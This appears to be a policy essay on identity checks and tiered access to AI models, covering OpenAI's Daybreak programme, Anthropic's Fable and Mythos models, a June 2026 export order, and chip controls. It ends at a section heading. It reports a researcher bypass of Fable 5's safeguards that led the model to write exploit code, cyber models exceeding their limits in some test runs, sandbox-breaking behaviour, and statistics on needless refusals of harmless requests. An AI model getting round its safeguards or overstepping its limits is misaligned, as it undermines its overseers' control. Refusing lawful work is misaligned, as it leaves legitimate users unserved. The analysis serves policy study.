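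The scheme only works for tools that stay on a host's computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools had high potential for misuse and could be obtained without an identity check. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) suggests that funders offer developers cheap or free computing if they host their tools under access controls, which would remove one reason to publish them. As of July 2026, no one had systematically used institutional verification for AI biosecurity, according to *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how well models refuse dangerous biology questions.

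### The evidence from banking

Research gives little support to Feldman and colleagues' description of the banks' system as a proven model. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol asked whether the system was the world's least effective policy experiment. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the central argument against it, that authorities recover about $3 billion a year of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1%, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, a hundred times what the authorities recover.

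The first of those ratios is unreliable. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* finds no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, which is the figure the $3 billion must be divided by. Pol admits that his calculation is rough and complains that the system has never had a proper measure of success.

Another reply is that seizures are the wrong measure. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a blog post, cites records that Dutch police seized from six cash-smuggling operations between 2003 and 2011. Sending drug money to Colombia as banknotes cost 10–15% of its value. For a typical package of €300,000, that came to €30,000–45,000, compared with roughly €1,500 for a bank transfer. If bank checks forced the traffickers to use couriers, they made moving the money much more expensive even when the police seized nothing.

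That is the right way to think about AI access too, but six operations that police happened to catch are weak evidence. A reader of the post also objected that the underlying study offers its explanation for the couriers only as speculation. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed far more research and found no evidence that money laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Both findings could be true if having some checks imposes a large cost on criminals but decades of additional rules have added little to it.

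Nazzari and Reuter did find one clear benefit: bank records help the police build cases against criminals they are already pursuing. Banks' reports frequently support investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). For AI companies, this suggests that identity records may be more useful for tracing a misuser afterwards than for keeping one out. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the victim could not tell whose agent had attacked it.

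Egan and Heim cite costs of $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. American Banker reports an industry group's survey of 19 large banks. Their 16 million alerts in 2017 led to 640,000 reports of suspicious activity and 5.2 million reports of cash transactions. Law enforcement followed up 4% of the suspicious activity reports and under 0.5% of the cash reports. These figures suggest that banks report far more than anyone can read, although the industry group has an interest in making the reports look useless, and a report that nobody follows up at once may still help later.

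Banks also have mixed motives, because a money launderer can be a profitable customer. For more than a decade after the main US law took effect, regulators hardly enforced its reporting rules and banks mostly ignored them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Fines have since become far larger without solving the problem. TD Bank, whose compliance programme had looked adequate on paper, pleaded guilty in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties after failing to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions (*Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks more by results than by procedure, but also taking action against them less often.

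AI companies have the same conflict of interest, so a legal duty to collect passports could easily produce a programme like TD Bank's. It would be better to test whether a provider can spot a fake customer, and to record the price of an unlawful account before and after a new check.

Identity checks may be less effective for AI services than for banks. A drug trafficker who wants to spend money openly must eventually bring it back into the lawful economy, and banks across the world follow broadly similar rules. But someone who wants a model's help needs only the answer, and can try a provider with weaker checks or an open-weight model with none.

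### What monitoring can repair

*A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues against broad know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI. It gives the example of two customers who send the same prompt, asking for help to map a network's exposed services. One is testing a rural hospital's defences and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. Their passports would not show which is which, and asking their purpose would not help because the criminal would give the same answer as the honest customer.

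Monitoring can help here because the criminal has to keep up the false story. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million customers, of whom 100 are planning attacks. Its monitoring flags 90 of them, along with 0.1% of everyone else, which is about 1,000 innocent people, so only 8% of the flags are right. If verified employers and declared projects let reviewers clear 800 of the innocent customers, the share rises to 31%. But if 30 of the attackers have a convincing false employer, reviewers clear them as well, and relying on those details has made monitoring worse in the cases that matter most. Reviewers should therefore treat verified details as one piece of evidence and never clear a customer on them alone.

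Borrowed and forged identities are also easier to catch in use than at sign-up. People sell their face scans cheaply, as the resale trade shows, and a live selfie shows only that the right person was present at that moment. An account that one programmer opened and forty strangers now use will probably look odd within days. ByteDance's engineers are harder to catch because each was a real person doing ordinary programming. The provider would have to notice that many separate subscribers were working on the same company's software, which means examining the content of lawful work.

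Monitoring comes too late when one or two answers can cause serious harm. Feldman and colleagues also accept that a real scientist at a real institution could misuse a tool slowly and carefully without standing out.

Monitoring strengthens the privacy objection. Cato warns that descriptions of customers' security work, collected in one place, would show a thief which companies have unfixed weaknesses. Researchers and journalists might also stop asking legitimate questions, or move to models that no US company can observe. Providers can reduce the danger by keeping less data and deleting it sooner, but then they have less to compare. Checking only the users of the riskiest capabilities avoids much of this trade-off, and Cato considers KYC sensible when a company gives a few partners early access to its best systems.

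Monitoring could help lawful users most by reducing the number who are excluded. Banks under pressure from regulators often drop whole groups of customers because that is cheaper than examining each one, and The Regulatory Review lists non-profit organisations among those harmed. An AI company can similarly exclude people whose only document is a temporary paper one, independent scientists, or every employee of a Chinese-owned firm. It would exclude fewer of them if it let them use less dangerous capabilities and monitored that use. OpenAI took a version of this approach with the Singapore subsidiaries. How well it worked depends on how long the suspected copying by Alibaba-linked users had gone on before OpenAI stopped it.

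## Restricted models for verified users

AI companies can use identity checks to decide how much a model will do for someone, as well as whether that person may use it. An access tier is a level of model capability or permission open only to users who meet set conditions. Most customers get a model with strict safeguards, while vetted customers get one that refuses less or a more capable one that the company does not sell to the public.

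The best-developed access tiers are for cybersecurity, where a filter strict enough to stop an intruder also stops a programmer checking their own code for vulnerabilities. Tiers let a company keep the filter strict for unverified users and relax it for those it has verified. They are a form of regulatory redesign, because an attacker who wants a restricted model has to pass as a security professional and keep behaving like one.

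### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI announced its programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a few invited organisations got more permissive models. In April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse fewer security tasks.

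By May the programme had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the models responded at each level when asked to demonstrate how a published flaw could be exploited. The default model declined and offered safer help. For a verified user, the same model wrote the demonstration but would not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, wrote the demonstration and ran it against a live system.

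On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the levels into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red, for simulated attacks and advanced research. Filters outside a model can block a request, and the model can also refuse it because of its training. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's leading general model, but left its training unchanged. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

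OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests involving advanced attack techniques. Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue approval therefore made almost no difference for the most sensitive work, and nearly all the extra capability and risk came with Red. The announcement gives no comparable figure for ordinary defensive work, where Blue should help more.

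OpenAI has since added a further level for GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to selected Red customers on 5 November. OpenAI's help page sets out the present arrangement:

| Level | Who can get it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
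| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on newer general models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity model |

Applicants may have to describe their security work, what they want the model for and which accounts will use it. Individuals must be at least 18. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval, and approval takes effect only when an administrator turns on Daybreak for particular staff or projects. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into products for their own customers, so a transfer station could not lawfully operate under this program.

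#### The identity check and the hardware key

Individuals prove their identity with a government ID through Persona, a contractor that also checks Anthropic's users. OpenAI also considers other signs, such as the condition of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

An approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because it comes with the access its owner was vetted for. Such thefts were a realistic worry. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026), researchers found login details said to come from 20 million ChatGPT accounts. Intruders also got into internal systems at Vercel, a web-hosting company, by taking over a third-party AI account.

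From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to turn on a stricter account setting. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) explains that this setting disables passwords, stops account recovery by email or text message, and signs users out sooner. From 1 September, individuals also needed a hardware key, a small device holding a sign-in credential that cannot be copied to another device. Existing members had until 1 October to comply. A thief who tricks a member into revealing a password cannot sign in without the device. The burden is modest (a discounted pair of keys cost $68), but a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

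The hardware key would not have stopped a group like Storm-2139, which stole API keys from businesses. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that OpenAI added a control for GPT-6 Cyber that, by default, accepts API requests only from networks OpenAI has approved for the customer. A stolen API key alone would therefore not work from the thief's own network.

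### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview for defence. The model had already found "thousands" of major vulnerabilities, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026). Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release, but it released a public version nine weeks later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

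That version was Fable 5. Anthropic reserved its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for partners. A government order took both models offline for part of June, but Anthropic has kept this division in later releases. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* lists both at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so customers cannot get Mythos by paying more.

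Fable 5.2's filters redirect some requests to other models, including those for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 the biology ones, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because Fable and Mythos share a model, anyone who got past Fable's filters would presumably reach much of what Mythos can do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has had extra training, so someone who got past the filters on the public GPT-6 Astra would still face a model that refuses more than Cyber and is weaker at most hacking tasks.

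Security teams apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic ran the programme alongside Glasswing for six months and then expanded it to three tiers, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. This route restricts the task more than the customer, which could spare some lawful users a vetting process.

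The Life Sciences Verification Program is a separate route for biologists that gives approved organisations access to Mythos 5.2 for their biology work. Without the programme, Opus 5 could answer many of a vaccine developer's questions instead of Fable 5.2. The programme admits organisations, much like the scheme in which universities and companies vouch for their scientists, so a convincing front company could undermine both.

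The argument for tiers is also weaker in biology. In cybersecurity, early access gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get a similar model, but nobody can patch the human body the same way. The programme's main benefit is the lawful research it unblocks, which has to outweigh the risk of admitting the wrong applicant.

### Evidence that the tiers help

Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic has not published how serious these vulnerabilities were or how many the organisations fixed. One analyst at Booz Allen, a US government contractor, used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that the company said would previously have taken a larger team several months.

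OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). The Linux work cost $1.2 million (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*), or about $1,270 per exploitable flaw. Many attackers could afford this, which supports restricting the model. But OpenAI's own staff did the work, so it does not show that giving outsiders access helps.

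Mozilla provides better evidence because it is an outside user. One of its engineers said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 across successive scans of the company's Firefox browser, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Anthropic published this testimonial with the release, so it may not be typical of customers' experience.

#### Lawful work that the safeguards block

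By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's staff had been unable to use frontier models while responding to the break-in at their company, and that he thought Blue would fix this (*OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*). Blue did fix it for the models available then, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue, so a responder in the same position would now need Red approval or an older model.

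Anthropic reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old. If so, more than half of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless, and unverified users also needed relief from unnecessary blocks.

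#### Failures inside the restricted tiers

OpenAI has disclosed one technical fault in its verification process, which led it to remove some individuals' Blue access and tell them to apply again. Its help page does not include the number of accounts affected or whether the fault had let in people who should have failed. If it had, the hardware key would have been protecting the account of someone who should not have had access.

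A properly vetted customer can also lose control of the model, and an identity check does not reduce this risk. In tests without safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 5.51% of graded runs, according to IBTimes Australia, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. OpenAI was offering the older model to Red customers from August.

#### How to measure the effect on misuse

OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but that number does not show how many of them misuse it. The figures above also don't compare misuse with and without tiers. Any such comparison would depend on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with GPT-6 Cyber. Restricting the model almost certainly prevents misuse if OpenAI would otherwise have sold it to everyone, but offering it to vetted customers can only add misuse if the alternative was keeping it in-house. OpenAI rates the model's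 hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, so keeping it in-house was a serious alternative.

A company could test a verification requirement on less dangerous requests, such as those for demonstrations of old software flaws that nearly everyone has patched. It would choose unverified accounts at random and let half make these requests without verifying, while the other half had to verify first. Investigators who did not know which rule applied to an account would judge whether its owner had misused the answers. The company would also count the lawful users who gave up at the identity check. The test would be limited to less dangerous requests because no company could responsibly give its strongest hacking model to random strangers as an experiment.

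Misuse is rare, so the groups would have to be large. Suppose one account in 10,000 misused the model under the stricter rule and two in 10,000 did under the looser one. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 235,000 accounts in each group. Daybreak's thousands of members are far too few, but ChatGPT has enough ordinary users.

In a smaller test of the vetting itself, the company could hire people to apply with invented employers and projects, then record how many it approved and how long they took to prepare. This would show how easily impostors can become verified users, though it would not measure harm.

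### Who gets access, and for how long

In April OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and more automation, but its current criteria leave a lot to judgement, since they include an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Support staff cannot overturn a failed individual verification or explain the checks behind it.

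The choice of members also has commercial consequences. Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which sell security products, were among the first users of GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI's approval gave them a tool that some competitors lacked. OpenAI sells to the same market, which the research firm Gartner expected to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the previous year's figure. Outsiders have little means of checking whether OpenAI picked its members fairly, although these facts do not show that it picked them unfairly.

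In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than AI companies, define the tiers and the conditions for entering them. They argue that developers can set tiers quickly but without independent verification, while legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and coarse. The proposal has no data on misuse, and a public body might take too long to approve a hospital during an attack. A lighter remedy would leave approvals with the companies but have an outside body hear appeals and publish rejection rates by country and size of organisation.

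Small defenders already object to Daybreak because individuals, however skilled, can't apply for Red and so generally can't get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest general models. The Vanguard USA reported that some researchers told TechCrunch the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, points to the volunteers who maintain open-source software that large companies depend on. These volunteers must deal with the flaws that other people's models find, but they don't have corporate security budgets.

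OpenAI has answered part of this complaint by committing $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. Local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register interest. The money removes the cost, but users still need approval. Maintainers may benefit more from finished patches than from access to a model, because nobody has to vet the person who receives a patch. OpenAI sent the maintainers of the Linux kernel 304 critical findings with proposed patches, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

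Foreign defenders face a harder barrier. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI was tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions when it introduced the hardware keys, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security*. There is a reasonable case for these limits, since a government can direct a security team as easily as any other company. But people everywhere run Linux, and attackers can still use an unpatched server in an excluded country to attack systems elsewhere. Sending patches abroad would also avoid much of this conflict.

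These drawbacks would be easier to justify if the restrictions kept dangerous capabilities scarce for a long time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, was comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In its 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that this result does not predict how soon such models will match Mythos Preview, which made a larger jump in capability. Five months is therefore a rough guide to the head start, and companies should plan for it to be short.

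The value of a short head start depends more on how many flaws defenders fix than on how many they find. Suppose, for illustration, that they find 30,000 flaws a month and fix 20,000. After five months, 50,000 known flaws would remain unfixed, and a rival model could find them. Admitting more organisations to search for flaws would only lengthen that list unless those organisations also brought people to make repairs. Anthropic expects verifying the findings to become a bottleneck and advises technology managers to set aside more staff for checking and repairs.

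A system of restricted access can still be useful after a rival catches up with one model, because each new frontier model can give defenders another head start. But once attackers can download an equally capable model, refusing lawful users access to the restricted one protects very little and still slows those users down. Companies should therefore move each restricted capability to a more open tier as open-weight models reach it, and publish the test results that trigger the move.

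## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, it received a letter about the models from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a government licence before sending or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

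A foreign person meant anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, and any company incorporated abroad. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Americans could lawfully keep using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American. Within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

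The photo-ID checks that Anthropic began for some users in April would not have solved this problem, because the company accepts driving licences, which usually don't show nationality.

On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first, presumably because it had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were.

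### The government's case and Anthropic's answer

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks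 of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the same material and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order did not keep that ability from any foreign attacker. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but Amazon and the government have the report and could repeat the tests.

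The government's case rests on more than those flaws. A technique that exposes minor flaws may expose serious ones once somebody develops it further, and officials could hardly have known within three days whether this one would. Fable's safeguards were also the only thing preventing the public from using Mythos's hacking capabilities. These are good reasons for a quick, temporary stop while experts test the model, but they don't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users had no need to get past Fable's safeguards.

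Kessler said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, assesses such risks. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the revised safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department's own experts may have thought highly of the safeguards that the department treated as inadequate in its order, though even strong safeguards can be too weak for a very capable model.

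Some critics suspected that the export order was retaliation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, the two were still in court over the label, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which makes retaliation a less convincing explanation. The request to OpenAI was still gentler than the order to Anthropic, which was backed by penalties.

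Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether the department had first invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, whether it had judged all models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. An answer to the first of these questions, with dates, would show whether Sacks's account is accurate.

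### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters take effect at once, with no public consultation. Kessler said they don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, and that this one had no interagency review.

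The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, considered the legal framework plausible on its face. But he thought its strength depended on what exactly the government was trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But customers never receive the weights, so this control would affect only foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to repair the safeguards.
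- **Dangerous answers.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which could include an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool. To ban every use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers.
- **Any use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use US software over the internet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change this, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not go that far.

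The published letter relied on the broadest of these claims. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular answers. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights or the code.

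The department could reply that adversarial distillation makes access almost equivalent to a release. The essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

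The provisions the letter cited also fitted the order poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and identified no such use. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process this law requires.

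The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing that using a model over the internet is not an export. The government lifted the controls a week later after negotiating with Anthropic. Lifting them did not settle whether the government could lawfully issue a similar order again.

### How the order compares with narrower measures

| Measure | Who lost access | Speed | Cost to lawful users | Could it last? |
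|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Every user of both models | Hours | Up to two and a half weeks without the models | Probably not, given the legal doubts and commercial damage |
| New filter on Fable 5 | People using the reported bypass | Under three weeks | More harmless coding requests blocked | Until someone finds another bypass |
| Account ban | One account holder | Sometimes within hours | Some wrongful bans | Until the user gets another account |
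| Anthropic's ownership rule | Companies with majority owners in barred countries | Immediate on paper, slower in practice | Harmless work at those companies | Yes, though some companies evade it |
| Access tier | Anyone without approval | From the model's release | Vetting, delays and refusals | Until open-weight models catch up |

The order was the most thorough of these measures because no account gave access to Fable 5 while Anthropic had it switched off, whereas a transfer station can replace a banned account. Users could still move to other models, which Anthropic said could do everything shown in Amazon's report.

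Security teams that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems also lost access to it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. By contrast, Anthropic said nobody had told it of a bypass that had led to actual harm.

Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and lets people keep using Fable 5 for other work, though it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic needed time to build and test the filter, and a short suspension of Fable 5 could have provided that time. The government allowed vetted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. If it had let them keep access throughout, those defenders would not have gone two weeks without the model.

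A long suspension would have been hard to sustain. Rozenshtein noted that the government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same work. A government could use such a scale to decide when to suspend a model, provided that someone other than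 the developer did the scoring.

### The voluntary framework and the first release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, received them. A classified test of hacking ability would determine which models the order covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

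By May, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI had all already agreed to let the US government's CAISI examine unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The executive order went further by letting officials help choose who outside the company would get a model first.

OpenAI's experience suggests how much influence this gave them. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it had told the government who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

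Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's model will find it hard to refuse a request. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's route.

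The weakness in the argument is that the government lacks the dependable power to refuse that a true licensing system would give it. Its power here rests partly on an untested reading of export law, and a company that went to court might win. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. However, few companies would want to keep a new model off the market while they waited for a ruling, so the threat can work even if its legal basis is weak.

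Other critics think the government has too little power. Just Security also published an argument that pre-release review should have been mandatory, because a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that declines to take part. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. They all object more to how the government used its power in June than to the power itself.

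The voluntary framework has not made that process more transparent. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It reportedly does not restrict open-weight models once a developer has released them (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026), though The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that it might cover open models later. In October, the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

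Much of what is publicly known as of December 2026 comes from the government's description of documents that it refuses to release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records in September. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 of them, totalling 60 pages, and provided only an index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the names come from confidential customer lists.

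The earliest of those messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release and more than a month before the framework was complete. Officials were approving early users before they had finished writing the rules. The index does not name the companies or models involved, so it cannot show whether the government treated competitors alike.

Outsiders have also lost a source of independent evidence. The testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Superintelligence, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to N+'s November report, *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review, the time limit for a decision and the number of models they have delayed, and none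 of this would reveal any company's customers.

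## Smuggled AI chips and rented computing power

Export law suits AI chips better than it suited Fable 5, because anyone who sells a chip abroad has to ship it across a border. The United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips since 2018, partly to limit China's use of them for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. BIS, the agency behind the Fable order, runs these controls too.

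Chips are the part of the AI supply chain most like ordinary contraband. Nvidia dominates the market, and few factories can make its most advanced products. Each chip has a serial number, so an investigator who finds one can ask who first sold it. Chips travel in heavy servers that need freight companies and customs papers, whereas a model's weights can be sent abroad over the internet. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, so there are few big buyers, and each needs a building with a large electricity supply. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

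### How many chips reach China

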